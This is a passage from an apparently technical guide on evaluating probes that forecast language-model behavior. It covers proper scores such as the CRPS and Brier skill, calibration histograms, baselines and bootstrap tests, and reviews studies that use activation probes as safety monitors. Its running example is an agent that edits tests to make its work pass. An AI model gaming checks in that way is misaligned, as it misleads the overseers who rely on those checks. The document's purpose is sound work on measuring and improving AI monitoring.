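where Y and Y′ are two independent runs and G is their true distribution. The right-hand side is a squared distance between the forecast and true distributions, and it is zero only if they are the same. In the example, two runs differ by 5 on average, so the evaluator subtracts 2.5. The fixed forecast's score falls from 5 to 2.5 and the split forecast's from 2.5 to 0. The integral gives the same values. The true G is 0.5 everywhere between 0 and 10, and the fixed forecast's F is 0 or 1 there, so the squared gap is 0.25 over a range of 10.

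With K runs, the evaluator takes half the average absolute difference over all pairs of different runs. Suppose four runs give 0, 10, 10 and 0 edits. Four of the six pairs differ by 10 and the other two by 0, so half the average difference is 3.33. The estimated distances are 1.67 for the fixed forecast and −0.83 for the split one. These estimates are noisy, but over many prompts they average 2.5 and 0 if the evaluator keeps the negative values. For a yes-or-no behavior, the method reduces to the earlier correction for squared error.

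The method depends on reruns, so meteorologists can't use it for a single day. Like the earlier correction, it doesn't change which of two forecasters scores better on the same runs.

### Forecasts of a central value

Evaluators can use the CRPS to compare probes that forecast one value with probes that forecast a distribution, because it equals the absolute error when a forecast is a single number.

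The remaining-length probes of Merzouk and colleagues forecast a single value. One version estimates the total length of an answer from the last token of the prompt, and another estimates, at every token of the answer, how many are still to come. They trained both on squared error, which is minimized by forecasting the mean, but scored them by absolute error, which is minimized by forecasting the median. The mean and median can differ a lot when a few answers are very long. If four answers have 100 tokens and a fifth has 600, forecasting the mean of 200 gives an average absolute error of 160, while forecasting the median of 100 gives 100. This mismatch may account for some of the probes' reported error.

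To find out how much of the probe's error was unavoidable, Merzouk and colleagues drew ten new answers from Llama-3.1-8B to each test question in GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The answers' lengths differed from the median of all ten by 30.0 tokens on average. This underestimates the minimum possible error because each answer was included in the median it was compared with. Comparing each answer with the median of the other nine gave an average of 34.8 tokens, which is an overestimate because the median of nine answers misses the true median by chance. The minimum should therefore lie between these two figures. The probe's error was 42.3 tokens, about 8 to 12 more than that of the best possible central forecast.

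If the answer lengths for each question followed a bell curve, a perfect distribution forecast would score better than a perfect central forecast, with a CRPS of about 21 to 25 tokens instead of 30 to 35. An operator could also use it to work out how likely an answer is to exceed a token budget, which isn't possible from the central value alone.

The CRPS can also score the answers that Merzouk and colleagues excluded for reaching the limit of 1,024 tokens. In the Llama data, this exclusion removed under 1% of the GSM8K answers but 31% of the evaluation answers on OpenThoughts-1k, a set of long reasoning problems. An answer that reaches the limit is longer than every threshold below it, so an evaluator can score every answer by stopping the integral at 1,024.

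### Forecasts of quantiles

A probe can also describe a distribution by its quantiles. The 0.9 quantile, for example, is the value that 90% of runs should not exceed. The score for a single quantile is the pinball loss. For level τ, forecast quantile q and outcome y, it is

- τ(y − q) if y is above q
- (1 − τ)(q − y) if y is below q

At τ = 0.9, the loss penalizes forecasting too low nine times as much per unit as forecasting too high. Raising the forecast q slightly increases the expected loss at a rate of (1 − τ) times the chance that the outcome y is below q, and reduces it at a rate of τ times the chance that y is above q. These two effects cancel when a share τ of the outcomes lies below q, so the true τ-quantile gives the lowest expected loss. At τ = 0.5, the loss is half the absolute error.

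The CRPS is twice the pinball loss averaged evenly over all levels from 0 to 1. For the forecast fixed at 5, the loss averages 2.5 at every level, so the CRPS is 5, as before.

Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, used the pinball loss to train probes on Llama-2-7B. They gave the model a series of 3 to 40 numbers as text and drew 100 samples of its next number. The probe, a neural network with one hidden layer, took as input the activations of the last input token in the model's last eight layers. It forecast the 0.025, 0.05, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.95 and 0.975 quantiles. Because the numbers ranged from thousandths to thousands, one part of the probe forecast the order of magnitude and another forecast the value at that scale.

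A plain average of the pinball losses at these seven levels would still be a proper score, but it would approximate the CRPS poorly. Four of the levels lie in the outer 5% at either end, so the average would weight the tails far more heavily than the CRPS does. That may suit a monitor that has to warn of extreme outcomes. An evaluator who wants to approximate the CRPS should weight each level by the range of levels it represents.

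### Forecasts that consist of samples

Some forecasters produce random samples instead of a formula or quantiles. The evaluator can then estimate both terms of the CRPS from m samples, but a common method is biased. It averages |X − X′| over all m² ordered pairs, including the zero distance between each sample and itself. This makes the average too small by a factor of (m − 1)/m, so the forecast gets too little credit for its spread.

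In the example, a forecaster who gives two samples from the correct 0-or-10 distribution would score 3.75 on average instead of 2.5. With ten samples, the score would be 2.75. The forecast fixed at 5 has no spread, so it would still score 5. Waghmare and Ziegel correct this by averaging only over the m(m − 1) pairs of different samples.

This bias penalizes spread, so it can change which forecaster scores best. If outcomes follow a bell curve, a forecaster who submits ten samples gets the best uncorrected score by drawing them from a distribution whose standard deviation is 18% too small. With 64 samples, the best standard deviation is about 3% too small. Ferro found the same fault in scores for weather ensembles, and the same correction works for language models. The correction assumes independent random samples, so an evaluator shouldn't apply it to evenly spaced quantiles.

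### Histograms and interval coverage

Meteorologists check where each outcome fell within its forecast distribution to find out whether forecasts were too narrow, too wide or too low. The probability integral transform (PIT) of an outcome y is F(y), the forecast probability of a value no greater than y. If the forecasts are right, 10% of outcomes fall in each tenth of the forecast distribution, such as between the 0.1 and 0.2 quantiles, so a histogram of the PIT values is flat. Gneiting and colleagues recommend 10 or 20 bins for the histogram.

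When the forecast consists of samples, the evaluator ranks the outcome among them and plots the ranks in a rank histogram, whose shapes have the same meanings. The table shows what happens when the outcomes follow a bell curve but the forecast has the wrong width or center.

| Forecast | Outcomes in its lowest tenth | Outcomes in its highest tenth | Shape of histogram | Outcomes inside its 90% interval |
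|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 10% | flat | 90% |
| Half the right standard deviation | 26% | 26% | U | 59% |
| Twice the right standard deviation | 0.5% | 0.5% | hump | 99.9% |
| Center one standard deviation too low | 1% | 39% | rises to the right | 74% |

The last column gives the coverage of the central 90% interval, which runs from the 0.05 to the 0.95 quantile. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the interval. Forecasts that are too narrow and forecasts that are off center both lower it, so you can't tell from coverage alone which fault caused a shortfall.

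When the outcome is a count, the histogram of F(y) needs a correction because even a perfect forecast may not make it flat. Suppose an agent is equally likely to make no edits or ten, and the forecast gives each a probability of 0.5. F(y), the forecast probability of at most y edits, is then 0.5 for runs with no edits and 1 for runs with ten, so the histogram has two spikes. The evaluator can fix this by replacing F(y) with a random number drawn uniformly between the forecast probability of fewer than y edits and that of at most y. Runs with no edits then spread over the range from 0 to 0.5, and runs with ten edits spread over the range from 0.5 to 1. In a rank histogram, the evaluator breaks ties at random. These corrections matter for agents because most runs may contain no unsafe edits.

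A flat histogram doesn't prove that the forecasts are good. Gneiting and colleagues simulated a forecaster, suggested by the meteorologist Hamill, whose forecasts were all wrong. A third were half a standard deviation too high, a third were half a standard deviation too low, and a third had a standard deviation 30% too large. These errors nearly canceled out, so the histogram looked flat and the 90% intervals covered 89.5% of outcomes. But the average CRPS was 0.61, worse than the ideal forecaster's 0.56. Always forecasting the long-run distribution also gave a flat histogram, with a CRPS of 0.78.

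Running each prompt many times can expose probe errors that cancel out across prompts. If the evaluator draws a separate histogram for each prompt, a forecast that is too high for one prompt can't offset one that is too low for another. If the evaluator pools all the runs into one histogram, the histogram's uncertainty bands should come from resampling whole prompts.

Piskorz and colleagues tested their quantile probes by coverage. On artificial series like those used in training, the 50% intervals contained between 48.2% and 52.7% of the model's samples, depending on the scale of the numbers, and the 90% intervals contained between 90.5% and 91.3%. These averages could hide intervals that were too wide for some inputs and too narrow for others. But the forecast distance between the 0.25 and 0.75 quantiles also closely followed the distance in the model's samples across inputs, which is good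 evidence that the probes captured differences in the model's uncertainty.

The probe's 90% intervals covered fewer samples when the test data differed more from the training data. The researchers collected about 45,000 real series from 31 data sets. Coverage was 88.5% when the probe was trained on other series from the same data sets, and 82.1% when the test data sets were absent from training. With a probe trained only on artificial series, coverage was 67.7%, so nearly a third of samples fell outside the interval instead of the expected tenth. If someone used the upper end of that interval as a safe limit, samples would exceed it far more often than expected.

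Piskorz and colleagues also report that a probe was as accurate as 20 to 25 samples from the model. This probe was separate from the quantile probes and forecast only the mean of the model's predictions. The target was the true next value of the series, not what the model would write. The probe's mean squared error was 0.0562, against 0.0555 for the average of 100 samples.

As a forecast of the model's own behavior, that probe was only as accurate as an average of far fewer samples. The drop in error between about 22 samples and 100 implies that the model's samples for one input have a variance of roughly 0.02. The probe's mean squared distance from the model's average was about 0.006, which is close to the error from averaging three or four samples. Both comparisons are legitimate, but a safety monitor needs the second one because it has to forecast the model.

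### Forecasts of vectors

Some forecasts concern many numbers at once. The energy score extends the CRPS to vectors by replacing the absolute difference with the ordinary straight-line distance:

Energy score = E‖X − y‖ − ½E‖X − X′‖

Gneiting and Raftery discuss the energy score as a generalization of the CRPS, and it is also strictly proper. It uses unsquared distances because squaring them would cancel out the forecast's spread and leave only the error of the mean.

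Unlike separate CRPS values, the energy score accounts for how the numbers vary together. Suppose an agent either edits ten tests and deletes ten log files or does neither, with equal chance. One forecaster gives this distribution, and another gives the right chances for each act but treats the two acts as independent. Each forecaster's two CRPS values add up to 5, but the energy score is 3.54 for the correct forecast and 4.27 for the other.

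He and Jiralerspong used the energy score for forecasts of a language model's activations. They forecast the average activation over all tokens of an answer, a list of 4,096 numbers from layer 18 of Qwen3.5-9B. Their two forecasters took the prompt's activations as input and were trained on 500,000 prompts from a collection of real chats, with four runs of each prompt. Both forecasters were far larger than an ordinary probe. One was a Gaussian, a bell curve in 4,096 dimensions, whose center was computed by a neural network with 134 million parameters. The other was a flow, a network with 353 million parameters that turns random noise into sample activations in small steps.

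The table gives their results on new prompts from the same collection and on two sets not used in training. The energy scores are divided by 64, the square root of the number of dimensions.

| Test prompts | Energy score, Gaussian | Energy score, flow | Variance ratio, Gaussian | Variance ratio, flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real chats | 0.0669 | 0.0675 | 1.53 | 1.30 |
| WeirdChat (prompts that elicit odd behavior) | 0.0698 | 0.0685 | 1.96 | 1.86 |
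| IFEval (instructions to follow) | 0.1033 | 0.1003 | 1.55 | 1.83 |

The two forecasters' scores differ by less than 3% on every set, but they include the model's own randomness. Subtracting half the average distance between runs of the same prompt would remove it, and four runs per prompt are enough for that. Without the subtraction, we can't tell whether a 1% gap is a small or large part of the error that a better forecast might avoid, or whether the higher scores on IFEval reflect worse forecasts or more variable answers.

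The variance ratio is the forecast variance divided by the variance observed between runs of the same prompt. It ranges from 1.3 to 2.0, which would make the forecasts' standard deviations 14% to 40% too large. However, the paper doesn't state whether it calculates the observed variance by dividing the sum of squared deviations by four, the number of runs, or by three. Dividing by four gives three quarters of the true variance on average, which would inflate every ratio by a third. If the paper divided by four, the corrected ratios would range from 0.97 to 1.47.

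He and Jiralerspong repeated the test with eight runs per prompt and 100,000 training prompts, which gave ratios of 1.52 for the Gaussian and 1.14 for the flow. With eight runs, the wrong divisor would inflate the ratios by only a seventh. Correcting for it would lower the Gaussian's ratio to 1.33 and the flow's to 1.00, so the divisor can't explain all of the Gaussian's extra spread.

Extra spread isn't necessarily a fault. Suppose a forecaster can't distinguish a prompt that always leads to no unsafe edits from one that always leads to ten. Its best forecast for both is an even split between zero and ten, which has a variance of 25, although the runs of each prompt don't vary. A forecaster that is unsure of the center has to widen its forecast, and none of these forecasters predicted the center perfectly.

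The way He and Jiralerspong chose the Gaussian's width may also have contributed. They picked the width with the best energy score on validation prompts, which can differ from the true width when the true distribution isn't Gaussian. For the agent that makes 0 or 10 edits, the Gaussian with the best CRPS has a variance of 36, or 1.44 times the true variance. A ratio of 1 is therefore a poor target in itself, and a rank histogram of the forecasts along a few chosen directions would be more informative.

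A forecast can predict the center of a distribution well and its spread poorly. When He and Jiralerspong forecast the activations of Gemma 4, their network explained about 85% of the variation in average activations between prompts. But the rank correlation between forecast and observed variance was only 0.37 for the flow and close to zero for the Gaussian. The Gaussian did so poorly because the version selected used the same spread for every prompt.

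### From an activation forecast to a behavior forecast

A forecast can predict activations well and still predict behavior poorly. Suppose all 4,096 numbers in the activation vary equally between prompts, and a forecaster predicts every one perfectly except the one that determines whether the agent edits a test. The forecast would explain 99.98% of the variation and have an excellent energy score, but it would be useless for predicting test editing. Errors in the directions where activations vary most affect the energy score most, and those may not be the directions that matter for safety.

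He and Jiralerspong tested forecasts of behavior separately. They trained linear probes to recognize behaviors from the activations of real answers, then applied the probes to forecasted activations. For the Gaussian and the flow, they averaged the probe's output over 1,024 samples. They compared the results with those of a direct probe, which predicted the behavior from the prompt's activations without forecasting the answer. The test covered 532 WeirdChat prompts with four runs each, and GPT-6 Luna judged the answers.

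Forecasting only the average activation gave a higher area under the precision-recall curve than the direct probe in all four groups of behaviors, although some gains were small. The activation forecasts therefore contained useful information about behavior. Using the full distribution didn't consistently improve on using the average, and the best forecaster differed between groups.

A probe's output is not a straight-line function of the activation. Suppose the weighted sum inside a linear probe is −4 in three quarters of the runs and 4 in the rest. The average sum is −2, which the probe converts into a probability of 12%. Converting each run's sum separately and then averaging gives 26%, so in this case the forecaster needs the whole distribution to get the probability right.

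He and Jiralerspong's measures may have hidden this advantage. AUROC and the precision-recall curve depend only on the order of the forecasts, so neither would show that the average activation gives probabilities that are too low. Brier scores for the same forecasts would show whether the distribution improves the probabilities themselves.

An evaluator should convert an activation forecast into a behavior probability, score that probability against judged runs, and score a direct probe on the same prompts for comparison. If the forecast scores poorly, the CRPS and a rank histogram can help find the cause. An evaluator can apply them to the weighted sum that the behavior probe computes, instead of to all 4,096 activation values, to see whether the forecast is wrong in the one direction the probe uses.

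## Measuring skill against baselines

A Brier score of 0.1125 means little until the evaluator knows how well someone could have forecast the same runs without the probe. Meteorologists use the word skill for accuracy relative to a reference forecast. Their guide *Forecast verification* lists three references that take no skill to produce: random chance, persistence (assuming that nothing will change) and climatology, which for a probe is the base rate. The skill score is

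skill = 1 − (average score of the probe) / (average score of the reference)

A probe with a perfect score of 0 would have a skill of 1. A probe that matches the reference has a skill of 0, and one that does worse has negative skill. The formula applies unchanged to probes and works for any score where lower is better and 0 is perfect. For example, *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (2026) applies it to the average CRPS.

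In the test-editing example, always forecasting the base rate of 0.45 scores 0.2475. Relative to that baseline, Probe S has a skill of 0.55, Probe F has 0.49, and a perfect forecast has 0.60.

The evaluator should average the probe's scores and the reference's scores separately, then divide the first average by the second. Averaging the ratios from each run instead would give too much weight to runs where the agent leaves the test alone, because the reference has a smaller score on those runs. In group B1, where p is 0.6, the forecast that scores best would then be 0.50.

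*Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) points out that even the ratio of averages is not strictly a proper score. The paper describes Winkler's fix, which gives each forecast its own divisor. With hundreds of prompts, the reference's average score hardly varies, so the distortion is negligible. An evaluator who is only choosing between two probes can avoid the distortion by comparing their Brier scores directly.

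### The ceiling on skill

A perfect forecast has a skill of only 0.60 in the example because the agent's behavior is partly random. *DriveOddsBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that generate driving videos, separates the parts. Let U be the irreducible uncertainty, I the extra error of the base-rate forecast, and D the extra error of the forecast under test. The two average scores are U + I and U + D, so

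skill = (I − D) / (U + I)

The highest possible skill score is I / (U + I), which is 0.1475 / 0.2475 = 0.60 in this example. If every behavior probability moved halfway towards 0.45, the maximum would fall to 0.15. A score of 0.14 would then be nearly perfect, though it would be poor in the original example. Skill scores from different models, temperatures or behaviors are therefore not comparable on their own.

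Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, points out that weather forecasts usually can't reach a skill of 1. He suggests dividing a forecast's improvement over the baseline by the improvement a perfect probability forecast would achieve, but adds that nobody knows the perfect forecast's score in practice.

Evaluators can estimate the true probability of a behavior by rerunning the language model, whereas meteorologists can't rerun the weather. The evaluator computes the squared error of both the probe and the reference against this probability, corrects for the small number of runs, and puts the results into the skill formula. In the example, this gives 1 − 0.0125/0.1475 = 0.92 for Probe S and 0.83 for Probe F. Probe S therefore achieves 92% of the largest possible improvement over the base rate.

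### Prompt types and varying climatology

Both probes look impressive against the overall base rate, partly because it is a weak reference. It doesn't distinguish routine tasks from very hard ones, though anyone who reads a task can tell which it is. A stronger reference forecasts each family's own base rate, which is 0.1 for family A and 0.8 for family B. Probe F makes the same forecasts, so this reference also scores 0.125.

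| Forecast | Skill against the overall base rate | Skill against each family's base rate |
|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Probe S | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Probe F | 0.49 | 0 |

Probe F's skill came entirely from telling the families apart.

Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, show how this error arises in weather verification. Hamill had earlier published results in which wind forecasts five days ahead looked much better than experience suggested. To explain such results, they imagine a planet with two islands where the weather is unpredictable, so the best possible forecast for each island is its usual range of temperatures. One island is warmer, and the event being forecast is a temperature above zero.

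The forecasters have no skill on either island. If the islands' average temperatures are one standard deviation above and below zero, the event has a probability of 0.84 on one island and 0.16 on the other. Pooling the islands gives a base rate of 0.5, and the forecasts have a skill of about 0.46 against that reference. Their pooled AUROC is 0.84, compared with 0.5 on each island. The apparent skill grows as the islands' climates move apart, although the forecasts for each island get no better.

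The effect is also large in real forecasts. Hamill and Juras checked 25 winters of US forecasts for more than 5 mm of rain, using a measure on which random yes-or-no forecasts score 0 and perfect ones score 1. The forecasts scored about 0.42 when all locations were pooled, but about 0.28 when the locations were sorted into six groups by how often such rain falls and the groups' scores were averaged.

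Data sets of prompts often mix types in the same way. *Confidence Without Cause* tested a finished probe on 15 new physics problems, each with one of two kinds of irrelevant detail. The pooled AUROC was 0.820, but it was 0.667 within one kind and 0.688 within the other, because the probe generally gave higher forecasts to one kind. These figures are imprecise, with only five problems of one kind and ten of the other, but the pattern is the same as for the two Django tasks.

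Hamill and Juras recommend calculating skill separately for each climate. An evaluator who needs a single number can combine the results in two ways. One adds up the scores over all the types before dividing, and gives Probe S its skill of 0.10. The other averages the skill of each type. Probe S's skill is 0.056 in family A and 0.125 in family B, so the average is 0.09. The first method gives more weight to types whose outcomes are more uncertain, so a type in which the behavior is uncommon hardly affects the result. The average is the better choice for an evaluator who cares equally about every type, as long as each type has enough runs for a stable ratio.

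The base rates should come from separate data. Suppose the evaluator has one run from each of 20 prompts in family A and computes the family's base rate from those same runs. Because the reference is then fitted to the outcomes it is scored on, its expected score falls from 0.09 to 0.0855, and probe S's skill in that family drops from 0.056 to almost zero. A base rate from 20 other runs errs in the opposite direction, raising the reference's expected score to 0.0945 and the probe's apparent skill to 0.10. With so few runs, neither skill estimate is very reliable.

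The evaluator of a probe has to decide what counts as a type of prompt, whereas weather stations have obvious locations and seasons. If the types are too broad, the probe gets credit for differences that anyone can see, and if they are too narrow, the reference becomes a perfect forecast. Against separate base rates for all four groups, Probe S would have a skill of −0.125. A sensible rule that makes the method work for AI monitors is to use only types that an operator could identify before the run without the probe, such as the task's source, its programming language or the tools available to the agent.

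Hamill and Juras also suggest redefining the event so that it is equally common everywhere, such as a temperature above the local median. This works for a quantity like answer length, where the event could be an answer longer than the median for its type of prompt, but it makes no sense for test editing. Their last recommendation, which applies to any event, is to run the base-rate forecast through the same code before scoring anything else and confirm that its skill is zero.

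### The baselines a probe should face

Other references use more information than past frequencies. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Baseline | What it requires | What it means if the probe has positive skill |
|---|---|---|
| Overall base rate | past outcomes | the probe distinguishes some prompts from others |
| Base rate by prompt type | past outcomes sorted by type | it distinguishes prompts of the same type |
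| Text classifier on the prompt | the probe's training prompts and labels | it uses more than the classifier could learn from the wording |
| Entropy of the model's output | the model's probabilities for its next token | it uses more than the model's uncertainty about that token |
| Language model reading the transcript | a call to a capable model | it forecasts better than that reader |
| k fresh runs | k more runs of the same prompt | it forecasts better than k reruns |

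Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The order in the table can vary. In *Confidence Without Cause*, a language model asked to judge the problems had an AUROC of 0.480, slightly worse than chance, while entropy reached 0.727.

Each baseline should make its forecast at the same moment as the probe, from all the text available by then. It should also produce calibrated probabilities, which entropy and a language model's stated confidence usually are not. Otherwise the probe may score better only because it has learned the right scale. For example, Probe S would have a skill of 0.70 against its own forecasts divided by ten, although both sets contain the same information. The evaluator can prevent this by fitting the two-number recalibration formula to every baseline on the held-out prompts used to recalibrate the probe.

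### What a probe is worth in fresh runs

Rerunning the prompt is the most demanding baseline. The earlier comparison of the probes with reruns used squared error, and it extends to the Brier score. If the forecast is the share of k fresh runs that show the behavior, the run being scored adds its own irreducible uncertainty to the forecast's squared error, so the expected Brier score is

p(1 − p) + p(1 − p)/k = p(1 − p)(1 + 1/k)

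Averaged over the four groups, this is 0.10 × (1 + 1/k).

| Fresh runs used as a forecast | Expected Brier score | Skill against the overall base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.150 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 0.1125 | 0.55 |
| unlimited | 0.100 | 0.60 |

Probe S again matches eight runs and Probe F four. In general, a forecast with Brier score B matches U / (B − U) runs. The constant forecast of 0.45 matches 0.10 / 0.1475, or about two thirds of a run. The forecast and the scoring must use different runs, because if a single run were used for both, the forecast would always equal the outcome and score a perfect 0.

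These numbers overstate the probes' skill, because a sensible forecaster would move the observed frequency toward a base rate rather than treat a single run as proof that the behavior always or never occurs. If V is the average squared distance between the behavior probabilities and that base rate, and the forecaster uses the best fixed weight for every prompt, the remaining error is U / (k + U/V). Knowing the base rate therefore reduces the error as much as U/V extra runs would.

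For the overall base rate, U/V is 0.68. For the family base rates, V is only 0.025, so U/V is 4. To someone who already knows the family base rates, Probe S is worth four additional runs and Probe F is worth none. Correcting for varying climatology therefore changes the equivalent number of runs as well as the skill score.

The formula comes from weather forecasts based on repeated model runs. *Ensemble size* (Leutbecher, 2017) cites a result by Richardson that the expected Brier score with M runs is (1 + 1/M) times the score with unlimited runs, and gives the same factor for the CRPS. The rule requires the runs to be statistically indistinguishable from the real weather, which no weather model fully achieves. Fresh runs of a language model are statistically indistinguishable from the run being forecast, provided the settings and the starting environment are the same.

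For a distribution forecast, the evaluator can replace the Brier score with the CRPS. The earlier comparison between Piskorz and colleagues' number-forecasting probe and three or four samples from the model was this kind of calculation, using squared error.

Few operators could spare the computing for eight extra runs before every agent task, and rerunning an agent with real tools could cause the harm that the monitor is supposed to prevent, so the baseline is mainly useful for comparison. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions* (2025) argues for probes because monitors that analyze a chain of reasoning or run a separate classifier can need a lot of computing. Reading an activation takes almost no extra computing. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* found that capturing one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model added no measurable delay when the model handled one request at a time.

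### How probes have done against these baselines

Lugoloobi and colleagues used question length and a classifier based on word frequencies as text baselines for their probes. On competition mathematics problems, the probes had rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.64 with the success rate, compared with 0.25 to 0.47 for the word-frequency classifier and 0.19 to 0.30 for question length.

For yes-or-no results in mathematics, the probe's AUROC was 0.05 to 0.20 higher than the word-frequency classifier's in all nine settings. In one setting, with Qwen2.5-1.5B, question length did better than the probe, with an AUROC of 0.73 against 0.68. Each figure is an average over three sets of problems, so the probe gained nothing by recognizing which set a problem came from. But one of the sets was the 2025 AIME competition, which has only 30 problems, so a third of each average is very noisy. The study is good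 evidence that the probes use more than surface wording, but it didn't include an entropy baseline or a language model as a reader, so a signal that is easier to obtain could still match them.

Levy and colleagues fine-tuned copies of OLMo-3-7B-Think to forecast, from one finished run, how often the model would repeat its answer. For comparison, two capable models without this training, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, made the same forecast after reading the same prompt, reasoning and answer. The rank correlation was 0.57 for the fine-tuned forecaster and 0.31 for each reader, and the forecaster used less than a ten-thousandth of the readers' estimated compute. The gap was much smaller on a second task, forecasting how much the answer depended on each part of the prompt, where the forecaster scored 0.73 and the readers scored 0.67 and 0.69.

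Some of the gap on the first task may come from varying climatology. The test pooled three data sets, and the forecaster had learned in training how consistent the model usually is on each, which the readers had no way to know. A version trained on the prompt alone reached 0.35, better than both readers, who also saw the reasoning and the answer. The separate results for each data set allow a fairer comparison.

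| Data set | Fine-tuned forecaster | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS (factual claims) | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| RuleTaker (logic puzzles) | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| TreeCut (math word problems) | 0.14 | 0.06 | −0.04 |
| Average of the three | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.21 |

The forecaster still did better on average, mostly because of the logic puzzles, but Claude did better on factual claims. Newer models have since surpassed both readers, so the comparison needs repeating.

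It is also weaker evidence for small probes than the headline result suggests. When Levy and colleagues froze the language model and trained only a small network on top of it, which is closer to an activation probe, the correlation fell from 0.57 to 0.48 on the first task and from 0.72 to 0.25 on the second. The frozen version did better than the readers on the first task but much worse on the second. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* gives stronger support for simple probes. A linear probe on the activations of a model's reasoning significantly outperformed every text-based method tested at predicting whether the final response would be safe. The study's monitors included humans and highly capable language models.

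Fomin, David and LeVi reported less encouraging results at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, they tested three ways of using internal states to predict a model's harmful actions before it takes them. With Llama-3.1-8B, probes identified the prompt's subject area almost perfectly (AUC 0.999). The best probe for future behavior had an AUC of 0.801, but its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. Probes trained on one subject area and tested on another showed no gain for five of the six pairs.

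The value of a 5.1-point gain depends on how often the majority guess is right. If the guess is right half the time, the probe removes about a tenth of its errors. If the guess is right 90% of the time, the probe removes about half of them. The failure to transfer is more serious. A probe would probably fail this way if it had learned which subject areas tend to produce harmful behavior, as Probe F has learned about its two families, but little about individual prompts.

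Separating two models is a different task from forecasting what one of them will do. In another of their tests, a score separated a fine-tuned Qwen model from its original version perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000, but never crossed its threshold in the 342 cases where the model continued with an unsafe course of action.

*Confidence Without Cause* contains the most careful comparison with a simple baseline. The researchers wrote each physics problem in four versions that differed only in an irrelevant detail, and labeled the problem sensitive if the model's probability for the correct answer fell by a factor of at least 1.65 between versions. On 135 problems, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.760, compared with 0.727 for a classifier that used only next-token entropy. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.074 to 0.141, so the probe's lead could easily be chance. A word-frequency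 classifier reached only 0.651, so the probe would have looked clearly successful if that had been the only baseline.

The Brier scores were 0.204 for the probe and 0.214 for entropy. Seventy of the 135 problems were sensitive, so always forecasting the base rate would score 0.250. The probe's skill is therefore 0.18 against the base rate and 0.05 against entropy, which leaves most of the possible improvement over either baseline unachieved. Irreducible uncertainty doesn't limit skill here as it does in the test-editing example, because the label comes from the model's probabilities and involves no random sampling.

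### Why activations hold no extra information

A model computes its activations from the prompt and its own weights. Someone who had both could compute the activations too, so the activations cannot contain anything that is absent from the two together. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* states this formally. Let O be everything visible when the monitor makes its forecast, A the activation and Y the later behavior. For a fixed model, A is a function of O, and

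I(Y; A | O) = 0

The left side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much A reveals about Y to someone who already knows O. A perfect forecaster working from the text would therefore do at least as well as any probe. Activations computed before the run contain no information about the later random draws, so a probe can't get below the irreducible uncertainty either.

In one of the ICML results, Fomin and colleagues compared two prompts to Gemma-3-27B that were identical up to a certain word. The model's internal states were indistinguishable until that word, so no probe could have told the two situations apart earlier.

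A probe can still beat a text classifier, because a real classifier is far from perfect. It has to learn what the text means and how this particular model responds to it from a few hundred or a few thousand labeled prompts. The language model has already extracted much of the meaning, and its activations may encode the relevant features in a form that a linear formula can use. In the test-editing example, a text classifier that learned only to recognize very hard tasks would match Probe F. With enough training prompts, it might learn to separate the groups within each family and beat Probe S.

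How much activations add to a text-based monitor depends on the task and the text baseline. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* measured this in four settings. For forecasts of whether Llama-3.2-3B would refuse a request, the text baseline included forecasts by a larger language model. Adding activations raised the AUROC from 0.899 to 0.935, and the gain was just as large on requests that weren't in the training data. For recognizing high-stakes requests, the baseline used only words, and adding activations raised the AUROC from 0.940 to 0.957.

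In the two tests with agents, the gains were 0.013 and 0.022, and the study counted neither as established. The 95% interval for the larger gain ran from −0.010 to 0.057. If the text baseline lacks something the model saw, such as a system prompt or a tool result, a gain may show only that the comparison was unfair.

A probe's lead over a text classifier shows that the activations make a forecast easier to learn. It isn't evidence that the model has a hidden intention that couldn't be inferred from its input. To show that probes need less data, a developer would have to train the probe and the classifier on increasingly large sets of prompts and compare their scores at each size.

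### Testing whether a difference is real

The probe and the baseline face the same runs, so the evaluator should test the difference between their scores on those runs. A paired bootstrap does this in four steps:

1. For each prompt, average the baseline's Brier score minus the probe's over all of its runs.
2. Draw as many prompts as there are in the test set, at random and with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
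3. Average the differences for the drawn prompts.
4. Repeat the draw 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

Suppose the evaluator tests Probes S and F on 100 prompts drawn from the four groups, with ten runs each. Each probe's average Brier score has a standard error of about 0.013, which is larger than the true difference of 0.0125, so comparing the two separate error bars would not show which probe is better. The paired difference has a standard error of only 0.0016, because the probes give identical forecasts for groups A2 and B1, the only groups with random outcomes. The 95% interval for the difference is about 0.009 to 0.016, which clearly favors Probe S. Pairing usually helps with real probes too, though seldom this much.

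The evaluator has to draw whole prompts, as with the bands on a reliability diagram. Drawing the 1,000 runs individually would make the interval less than a third as wide as it should be. Hamill and Juras note a similar problem in weather data, where neighboring points on the map have correlated errors. When prompts share a template, the evaluator should draw whole template groups. In *Confidence Without Cause*, 71% of the held-out problems shared a template group with training problems, so its intervals may be too narrow for new kinds of problems.

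Levy and colleagues added a permutation test. They repeatedly swapped the two systems' forecasts for randomly chosen prompts and counted how often this produced a gap as large as the real one. If the two systems were equally good, swapping their forecasts would make no difference on average.

Wheatcroft warns against applying such tests to the skill score itself, because it is a ratio and is biased in small samples. In his example, when two forecasters are equally good, the skill score computed from N cases averages −2/(N − 2) instead of 0, which is −0.11 for 20 cases. His advice to test the difference in scores applies equally to probes. The evaluator can then report the skill score to describe how large the difference is.

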